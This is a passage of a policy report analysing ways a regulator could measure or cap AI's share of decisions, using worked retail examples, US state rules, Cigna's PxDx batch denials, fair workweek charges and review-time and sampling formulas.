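| Only decisions on a list from before AI | 0% | 90% |
| Every decision, weighted by stakes | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| Only decisions with at least $100 at stake | 0% | 90% |

The takeover barely changes the plain share, but it raises each of the adjusted shares by more than 60 percentage points.

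### A fixed list of decisions

Under a fixed list, the regulator records which decisions people make on a base date and from then on calculates AI's share of only those decisions. The million added prices don't affect the share because they aren't on the list. New one-click approvals help the company only if they concern something on the list. For example, managers could click to approve the AI's prices for listed products. If each decision belongs to whoever makes the final choice, approving 400 of those 900 prices would cut AI's share from 90% to 50%.

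Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem with new goods. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods, so it rises when prices rise and not when people buy different things. A basket drawn up before a product existed leaves that product out. The US index did not include mobile phones until 1998, about 15 years after they went on sale.

Leaving new goods out of a price index is a flaw, but leaving new decisions out of a fixed list is useful at first, because a new decision takes none away from people. It becomes a flaw once the new decisions matter more than the listed ones. For example, AI's share of the retailer's list would stay at 0% even if the AI's individual prices had made the managers' list prices irrelevant.

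The regulator can't solve this just by drawing up a new list. A list made after the additions would contain 1,001,000 decisions, so AI's share would jump from 0% to 99.9% even though nothing at the retailer had changed. Price statisticians avoid such jumps by chain-linking. They compare each year with the one before, using goods on sale in both, and multiply the yearly changes together.

A regulator could chain-link human decisions in the same way. Suppose managers start with 1,000 decisions and AI takes over 100 in the first year, so they keep 90%. They also begin making 300 decisions about new products, which gives them 1,200 at the start of the second year. AI then takes over 300 of those, so they keep 75%. Multiplying 90% by 75% gives 67.5%, a chained loss of 32.5%. Measured against the original list of 1,000, AI's share would be 10% if the 300 decisions it took over in the second year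 were all about new products, and 40% if they were all about old ones.

Chain-linking still misses decisions that AI makes from the start. Suppose the retailer replaces a fifth of its products each year and has AI set the list price of every new one. No existing product moves from managers to AI, so the chained loss stays at zero, even though managers price only about 107 of the 1,000 products after 10 years. The original list also misses this change, because managers still price every product left on it. Price statisticians have the same problem with manufacturers who raise prices only when they release a new model.

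Listing types of decision instead of individual items would help. If the list includes "the list price of every product", AI's share after 10 years is 89%. This also works for the refund office that bought software when requests doubled from 100 to 200 a day. "Whether to refund a customer" was already on the list, so AI's share is 50%, and people would otherwise have done that half of the work. But the types must not be too broad. If the list includes "any price a customer pays", the million added prices count again.

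An item can also vanish from the list. Suppose the retailer abolishes the list price for 500 products and lets AI set individual prices instead. If the regulator deletes those 500 items, managers make all the remaining decisions and AI's share is 0%. If the regulator counts the items as taken over by AI, its share is 50%. The second figure seems better here, but it depends on the regulator's disputable judgment that the individual prices replaced the list prices. Counting every vanished item as taken over by AI would avoid the dispute, but it would also count items that vanished because the retailer stopped selling the product.

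The base date is also a practical obstacle, because many companies adopted software long before anyone thought to record which decisions people made. In airline pricing, for example, a list drawn up today would leave out decisions that people made before older software took them over.

### Weighting decisions by their stakes

Weighting decisions by their stakes requires no base date. The regulator divides the total stakes of AI's decisions by the total stakes of all decisions. New decisions tend to have low stakes, because lower costs make smaller cases worth deciding, so most of them would get little weight.

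They would still count, though. In the retailer's case, a million 20-cent decisions add up to $200,000, compared with $500,000 for the managers' decisions. A 20% cap would forbid the additions even though the managers had lost nothing.

The result also depends heavily on how much someone thinks is at stake. The next table keeps the managers' decisions at $500 and varies the estimate for each added price.

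| Stakes of each added price | AI's share after the additions | AI's share after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 3.8% | 90.4% |
| $0.20 | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| $2.00 | 80.0% | 98.0% |

A tenfold error could make the same additions look trivial or dominant. A high estimate also brings back the original problem, because the takeover then raises AI's share by only 18 percentage points.

Such errors are likely, because stakes depend on a comparison with a choice that nobody made. The retailer could estimate the stakes by charging random groups of customers different prices, but the regulator would then be relying on the retailer's own experiments. Another problem is that those experiments would measure the stakes for the retailer, not for its customers.

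Weights make padding harder only if the company can't choose them. After the takeover, AI makes decisions with $650,000 at stake, and the managers make decisions with $50,000 at stake. To bring AI's share down to 50%, the company would need human decisions with another $600,000 at stake. If each one-click approval counts as 20 cents, that takes three million clicks, which would cost about $50,000 a month at two seconds each and $30 an hour. If the company can rate each approval at $500, it needs only 1,200 clicks, which take 40 minutes and cost $20.

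Even when the stakes of each decision are measured accurately, adding them up can understate the combined risk. Suppose each of the million added prices has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the retailer loses very close to $10,000 every month. If a fault in the shared model instead makes all the prices wrong at once in one month out of 20, the average loss and the weighted share are the same, but the retailer loses $200,000 in the bad month.

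Some decisions have a joint effect larger than the sum of their individual stakes. Votes together choose a government, even though a single vote almost never changes the result of an election. Similarly, a system's choice of news article for one reader on one morning hardly matters, but billions of such choices with a slight political tilt could shift public opinion. To account for this, a regulator would have to assess the whole system rather than add up the stakes of its decisions.

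### Weighting by people or money affected

Recording how many people or how much money a decision affects is easier than estimating its stakes. A shop's accounts can show how much customers spent at prices set by AI. The senators who wrote to Delta asked for a count of this kind.

Figures from the music streaming service Deezer show how much a share by count can differ from a share weighted by use, although they concern songs rather than decisions. *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (The Star, 2026) reports that the service was receiving about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day by April 2026, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier. AI music made up 44% of new tracks but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October the number had reached nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all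 new tracks on peak days, while AI's share of streams was still 1% to 3%. A 40% cap on AI music would have been breached if it applied to uploads but would have had no effect on streams.

A third way to measure AI's share is to count the people it reaches. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Someone with one such track among 1,000 counts the same as someone who listens to nothing else, so this share can be high even when AI accounts for little of the listening. Few people seem to know what is in their playlists, since 74% of streaming users in the accompanying eight-country survey thought theirs contained no such music. Asking people whether AI had affected them would therefore give a poor estimate, so a regulator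 would need records.

The low share of streams partly reflects Deezer's policy of keeping tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations. Deezer had excluded more than 42 million such tracks by August 2026. Listeners might play more AI music on a service that promoted it.

People can also inflate usage figures. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still applies, genuine listening to AI music is about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams, so bots that play a track repeatedly can earn its owner money. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. If a regulator weighted decisions by how many people used them, companies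 would have a similar reason to inflate the use of human decisions.

A person and an AI system can also both affect the same money. If the retailer's AI adjusts a manager's list price before every sale, the manager and the AI each affect all of the retailer's revenue. The regulator would need a rule for dividing that revenue between them, and the choice of rule would largely determine AI's share.

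### Counting only significant decisions

A threshold gives small decisions no weight and counts the rest equally. The regulator has to apply it to both human and AI decisions, since including routine decisions in the total would understate AI's share of the important ones.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares definitions from two US states that a regulator could borrow. California's rules cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Colorado's law covers "consequential decisions" in the same areas and adds insurance and essential government services. It also covers offering people different prices or terms if this is likely to substantially limit someone's access, for example to housing.

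Both sets of requirements are due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI act that never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date.

The definition in Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes many of the decisions that AI adds in large numbers, including spam filtering, content moderation, product recommendations and routine scheduling. Roblox's billions of message checks would therefore not count toward the total. But excluding a whole category also removes its serious cases, such as a mistaken suspension that costs someone their income.

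A definition based on areas of life can also miss replacement. If the retailer sells ordinary groceries, its prices wouldn't normally count in either state, whether managers or AI set them. AI could then take over all 1,000 of the managers' decisions without changing its share.

Lawmakers and regulators can also change which decisions count. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records that the agency changed its definition of a significant decision after public comments. The agency also dropped profiling for behavioural advertising from the activities that would require a risk assessment. If a cap used such a definition, rewording the definition could change AI's share of a company's decisions even if the company still made them the same way.

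### When AI counts as having decided

The states also differ on how much AI must contribute to a decision for their rules to apply. California's rules apply only if AI substantially replaces human decision-making, which means no person is meaningfully involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies if the output "materially influences" the decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

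Suppose AI scores 1,000 loan applications and trained staff study every score and application before deciding. AI's share would be 0% under California's test, but it could reach 100% under Colorado's if the scores affected every outcome. California's test would also prevent a company from counting one-click approvals as human decisions when staff hadn't read the cases, if an auditor could tell which cases they had read.

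Colorado's attorney general has had to decide what counts as material influence. The law excludes factors that are "de minimis", or too minor to matter, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on this in August. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the stricter option would have counted any AI output that was more than trivial or incidental, even if other factors played a greater part. The alternative lets a company treat an AI output as minor when other factors played a significantly larger role. The department chose the alternative in its October draft, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

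The October draft presumes that AI influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and it was consistent with the outcome. A company can rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, and a simple calculation supports the objection. If AI and a loan officer each judge 95% of applications correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time. The presumption would therefore cover about nine in ten decisions even if the officer always decided before looking at the AI's answer.

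But an auditor can't observe influence directly. Without a presumption of influence, a company could claim every time that its staff had reached the AI's conclusion on their own. Making the company produce evidence seems reasonable, though it means AI's share would depend partly on how well the company keeps records.

Crenshaw also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed human criteria, such as "if-then" cutoffs, because these involve no discretion. That would fit a definition of a decision as more than applying a rule. The exemption could also cover a system like Robodebt, despite the harm it did.

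### Splitting large decisions into small ones

A company can avoid a threshold by splitting a large decision into smaller ones. Suppose the regulator counts only decisions with at least $100 at stake. The retailer hands 900 of the managers' monthly prices to its AI, which sets them daily. Each daily price has about $17 at stake, so none counts. The managers' other 100 decisions still count, so AI's share is 0% instead of 90%. Weighting by stakes would still give 92.9%, because splitting a decision doesn't change the total at stake.

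The retailer might make this change for ordinary business reasons, since AI makes frequent repricing easy. So the regulator couldn't rely on punishing deliberate evasion.

US banking law partly addresses splitting. Banks must add together the cash transactions a person makes in a day and report them if they total more than $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A regulator could likewise add together all the AI's decisions about one product in a month, which would bring the 900 prices back above the $100 threshold.

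But counting them together could also bring harmless additions back into AI's share. The retailer's million added prices average 1,000 per product, so each product's added prices have a total of $200 at stake. If they count as one large decision per product, AI's share after the additions is 50%, even though the managers still make all 1,000 of their own decisions.

A company can't avoid Colorado's law by splitting a decision so that AI ranks applicants and a person signs the rejections, because a ranking counts if it affects the outcome. The law is harder to apply when a price increase is split into small steps. If a landlord's AI raises a tenant's rent by $15 every month, no single increase may seem large enough to limit access to housing, but after a year the monthly rent is $180 higher.

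Auditors would have some useful records. Colorado requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for at least three years. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a company that turns someone down with AI's help to explain what the AI and any human reviewers did. An employer might disclose, for instance, that an AI score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. But these notices go only to people who are turned down, so they don't give the total number of decisions.

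The table compares the three adjusted shares on the qualities a regulator would need for a cap.

| | Ignores harmless additions | Detects replacement | Resists padding | Can be audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Yes, if the listed types are narrow | Yes, until listed decisions change or vanish | Against new approvals, but not against approvals of listed decisions | Yes, if records exist from before AI |
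| Weights | Partly, because small stakes add up | Yes, if the estimates are roughly right | Only if the company can't set the weights | Poorly for stakes, better for people or money affected |
| Threshold | Yes, if they stay below the line | Only above the line, and not if the company splits decisions | Only if empty approvals don't count as human decisions | Partly, if companies also record totals |

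## Absolute limits, human minimums and review time

Fixed lists, weights and thresholds still measure AI's share against a total, so changing what goes into the total changes the share. Other measures don't use a total. They limit the number of AI decisions, reserve some decisions for people, charge for decisions, or tie the number of decisions to the time people have to check them.

### A fixed number of AI decisions

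Suppose a regulator puts an absolute cap of 500 decisions a month on the retailer's AI. Adding 1,000 one-click human decisions wouldn't raise that limit, although it would raise the limit under a share-based cap. The managers would also keep at least 500 of their 1,000 decisions, as long as each AI decision replaces at most one of theirs.

But the cap rules out almost all of the million added prices, which replaced no human decisions. It also encourages replacement more than a share-based cap does, because replacing a human decision uses no more of the allowance than adding a new one. The claims office would therefore have AI take over the larger claims that staff now judge before having it examine any small ones.

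The right number also depends on the size of the company. A limit of 500 a month might severely restrict a national chain and have no effect on a corner shop whose owner makes 50 pricing decisions. A large company might also split into subsidiaries to get a separate limit for each.

An absolute cap, like a cap on AI's share, requires a definition of what counts as one decision. The delivery company would meet a limit of 1,000 AI decisions a day if the limit applied to its 240 changed instructions, but would exceed it if the limit applied to the 4,800 route plans that produce them. An absolute cap would also encourage companies to give AI fewer, broader decisions, such as one discount policy in place of 900 individual judgments.

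### Decisions that people must make

A human minimum requires people to keep making some decisions and allows AI to make the rest. It can be a fixed number, such as a rule that the retailer's managers must set at least 500 list prices a month. That duty stays the same even if AI adds a million prices. But the retailer could choose the 500 products that sell least, and managers could approve the AI's suggested prices for them in about 17 minutes, at two seconds each.

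Utah is using numerical thresholds to phase out human review in a trial of Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit manager, for the first 250 patients a doctor must review renewals before they go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 the review comes afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead puts the first threshold at 250 renewals for each class of drug and adds that about 10% of later prescriptions will be randomly selected for safety checks.

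A minimum of 250 protects less as the system grows. If doctors found no serious mistakes among 250 patients, they could only be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. If the system went on to serve 100,000 patients, that would still allow for up to about 1,200 serious mistakes. A 10% sample at least grows with the number of prescriptions.

Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Utah's medical licensing board called in April for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), says that doctors were still approving every renewal beforehand.

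It is harder for a company to keep people busy with unimportant decisions when a rule names the ones they must make. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may judge medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

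Like the Italian rule that reserves decisions to judges, this duty doesn't depend on the total number of decisions. If an insurer's software finds 1,000 more claims the insurer could refuse, clinicians have 1,000 more cases to consider, so adding AI work also adds human decisions.

Other states have followed with different wording. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four that restricted AI denials in 2025. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws on insurers' use of AI, and Manatt Health adds one from Minnesota. Iowa's law lets insurers use AI for the first review of a request but not as the sole basis for denying it. Arizona's law is stricter. According to the American Medical Association, it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent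 judgment. An insurer might argue that a quick signature satisfies Iowa's rule but would struggle to argue that in Arizona.

California's law sets deadlines for these reviews, generally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but it doesn't set a minimum time for a review. An insurer whose software flags twice as many claims can therefore meet the deadlines by hiring more clinicians or by having its current ones spend half as long on each claim.

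### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The health insurer Cigna had a human minimum long before these laws, since its doctors had to sign every medical denial. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

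At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 156 doctors.

Many of these decisions would not otherwise have been made. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim without reviewing it. The system, called PxDx, removed most of that cost. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. This fits the economic model, because cheaper processing led Cigna to replace a rule of paying every claim with decisions on individual claims. Patients then faced bills that Cigna used to pay.

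A share-based cap that credited each decision to whoever made the final choice would have counted all 300,000 decisions in Cigna's batches as made by its doctors. Cigna could then have automated more of its other work.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and applies only after treatment, so nobody is denied care. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) also denied in court that it is an algorithm. PxDx is older and simpler than today's AI, but a doctor can sign off on a recommendation without reviewing it whether or not AI produced it.

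Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead in March 2025. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not keep this promise by having an algorithm decide while a director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

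The ruling assumed that the patients' allegations were true, and no court has yet decided whether they are. Three patients lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that it had not used the system on them. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of a larger group. In a similar suit, a judge has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

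Real review costs money. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The judge noted that Californians can no longer get a lower premium by accepting insurance without a clinician's review.

### Charging for each decision

Instead of forbidding decisions, a regulator could charge for them. In the model of when to decide, a charge *f* adds to the processing cost λ, so deciding is worthwhile only when

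(*e* − *p*)(*R* − *r*) ≥ λ + *f*.

Suppose a prediction costs one cent and is right 10 percentage points more often than the rule. A $10 charge would raise the lowest stakes at which a case is worth deciding individually from 10 cents to $100.10. The charge restores some of the cost that used to keep people from deciding small cases individually.

American fair workweek laws work this way, although they charge employers for schedule changes rather than for AI decisions. Ten jurisdictions have passed such laws, which mainly cover large retail and restaurant chains. Employers must usually give workers their schedules two weeks ahead and pay them extra for later changes. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) gives New York City's rates for fast-food chains as $10 to $15 for adding hours and $20 to $75 for removing them, depending on how late the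 change comes.

If the delivery company had to pay drivers $2 for each changed instruction, 240 changes a day would cost it $480, whether the software had considered 4,800 plans or 9,600. The payment wouldn't depend on how often the software recalculates. It would also be the same whether a manager or software changed the schedule, so nobody would have to work out who made the decision.

The laws have slightly reduced late changes. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, surveyed more than 87,000 service workers over seven years and compared places that adopted the laws with places that didn't. Before the laws, 65% of workers in the affected places reported last-minute changes to the timing of their shifts. The laws cut that share by about six percentage points, though the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant under some other ways of weighting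 the data. The share of workers who got two weeks' notice rose by 13 points from 45%. They detected no effect on cancelled or on-call shifts.

The effect is modest partly because employers often don't pay. Equitable Growth's *Payment for schedule changes under Fair Workweek laws in three U.S. cities* (2025) reports a survey of 1,781 workers in Chicago, Seattle and New York. About 60% of those covered by the laws received extra pay the last time a manager asked them to work more or different hours, compared with 38% of those not covered. Only about a third of covered workers were paid anything when a manager sent them home early, about the same as elsewhere.

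Exemptions also weaken the charge. In Seattle, a manager who asks several people at once to stay late doesn't owe the extra pay to the one who volunteers. This exemption made 38% of covered workers whose shifts were extended ineligible for the extra pay. Some managers said the charge made them reluctant to extend shifts. Others used the extra pay to persuade people to stay.

Schneider and colleagues found the largest effects in New York City, which has also won the largest settlements from employers, and they suspect that enforcement explains the difference. They found no sign that employers made up for the charges by cutting wages or benefits.

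Pickens and Sojourner found no effect of New York's fair workweek law on fast-food employment. In their model, a charge for cancelling hours leads employers to schedule fewer people and keep more staff available to call in, while a charge for adding hours does the reverse. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025) attributes the result to these incentives offsetting each other. But Pickens and Sojourner think it more likely that none of the law's provisions had a large effect on employment, partly because they also found no effect in Oregon, where the law doesn't require employers to offer extra hours to existing staff first.

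A flat charge on every AI decision would have a serious drawback, because it would deter additions before it deterred replacements. At the claims office, a 10-cent charge would exceed the nine cents gained on each small claim but leave the replacements almost as profitable as before. Fair workweek laws avoid part of this problem by charging only for changes that burden a worker and giving that worker the money.

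### Limiting AI decisions by review time

A review-time limit allows only as many AI decisions as people have time to check. Let *a* be the number of AI decisions in a period, *q* the fraction that people review, *t* the time they spend on each review and *K* their review capacity, meaning the total time they have for reviewing. Then

*aqt* ≤ *K*.

Suppose the retailer has one reviewer who works 160 hours a month, or 576,000 seconds, and an AI that sets 1,000,000 prices. The reviewer can spend 0.58 seconds on each price, about half the time Cigna's doctors spent on a denial, or spend longer on fewer prices.

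| Fraction of prices reviewed | Prices reviewed | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.58 seconds |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5.8 seconds |
| 1% | 10,000 | 58 seconds |
| 0.48% | 4,800 | 2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.6 minutes |

If a regulator sets minimum values for *q* and *t*, the formula becomes a limit on AI decisions. For example, if people must review 10% of prices for two minutes each, one reviewer can support 48,000 AI prices a month. To keep all one million AI prices, the retailer would need 21 reviewers. Adding trivial human decisions wouldn't raise the limit, because only reviewing time counts.

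The cost of those reviews works like a charge on each decision. At $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1, so reviewing one decision in ten adds an average of 10 cents per decision. A charge of that size would lead the claims office to give up its additions and keep its replacements. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring less review where less is at stake. Reviewing one small claim in 1,000 would add an average of a tenth of a cent per claim.

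A real review also requires more than time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that when the volume is high, a reviewer can become a rubber stamp for options a machine has framed. They ask whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the machine's output. They don't measure how review gets worse as volume rises, and the formula can't either, because it counts a minute spent waiting to click the same as a minute spent thinking.

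A regulator could test reviewers by mixing decisions known to be wrong into the ones they review. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the company can estimate how many real ones that reviewer is missing. The planted cases would have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

### What a random sample can detect

If the retailer's reviewer spends two minutes on each of 4,800 randomly chosen prices, 995,200 prices go unreviewed. The sample can still give a good estimate of the overall error rate. If 5% of the prices are wrong and the reviewer recognises the wrong ones, they should find about 240 mistakes, and the estimate will usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%.

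This precision depends on the number of prices in the sample and hardly at all on the total. If the AI set ten million prices instead of one million, 4,800 reviews would measure the error rate almost as well. A growing total therefore distorts a sample's results much less than it distorts AI's share of decisions.

Rare mistakes are a different matter. The table shows the reviewer's chance of seeing at least one.

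| Wrong prices among 1,000,000 | Expected number in the sample | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 240 | Almost 100% |

Finding no mistakes in the sample would suggest an error rate below about 0.06%, but that could still mean 600 wrong prices in a million, or 6,000 in ten million. That may be acceptable for groceries but not for denials of medical care, where a sample can't replace individual review.

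The sample also gives less information about particular groups. If the retailer's 10 shops each account for a tenth of the sample, the estimate for any one shop is accurate only to within about two percentage points. A fault affecting 500 customers would probably put two or three wrong prices in the sample, and the reviewer might not notice what those customers had in common.

Faults that affect every decision are the easiest to find. If the shared pricing model got every price wrong in a given month, the first few reviews would reveal it. But reviews done after customers have paid would come too late to protect them.

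The best review speed depends on whether the goal is to correct mistakes or to measure the error rate. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of mistakes when spending two minutes on each price, but only 20% when spending 10 seconds. If 5% of prices are wrong, the slow reviewer finds 216 mistakes in a month, while the fast one finds 576 by checking 57,600 prices. The fast reviewer corrects more prices but reports an error rate of only 1%, while the slow reviewer reports 4.5%, much closer to the true 5%. Neither corrects much more than 1% of the 50,000 mistakes.

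### Reviewing the system's goals

Since one person can correct so few prices, some of the reviewer's time may be better spent on the AI's goals and limits. A manager who narrows the AI's allowed range from 20% either side of the list price to 5% affects all million prices with one decision. A reviewer could spend 20 hours a month on goals and limits and use the other 140 to sample 4,200 prices. The margin of error would rise only from 0.62 to 0.66 percentage points.

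This argument is strong when the people who set the goals are the ones whose influence matters. The retailer's managers would have far more control over prices this way than by glancing at each one for half a second. They could also use the samples to check whether the AI was following their instructions.

It is weaker when a decision harms someone who had no part in setting the goals. People at Cigna controlled the system's goals by choosing which tests went on the list. When they considered the nerve test, a company presentation acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience". Reviewing the goals gave Cigna's managers, but not the patients, influence over thousands of claims.

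For patients, individual review can be the only way to be heard. One patient, the physician Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an independent doctor read the records, seven months after the test, and found the test had been necessary. A regulator could also give patients more influence over the goals, for instance by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials and letting those doctors remove a test from the list.
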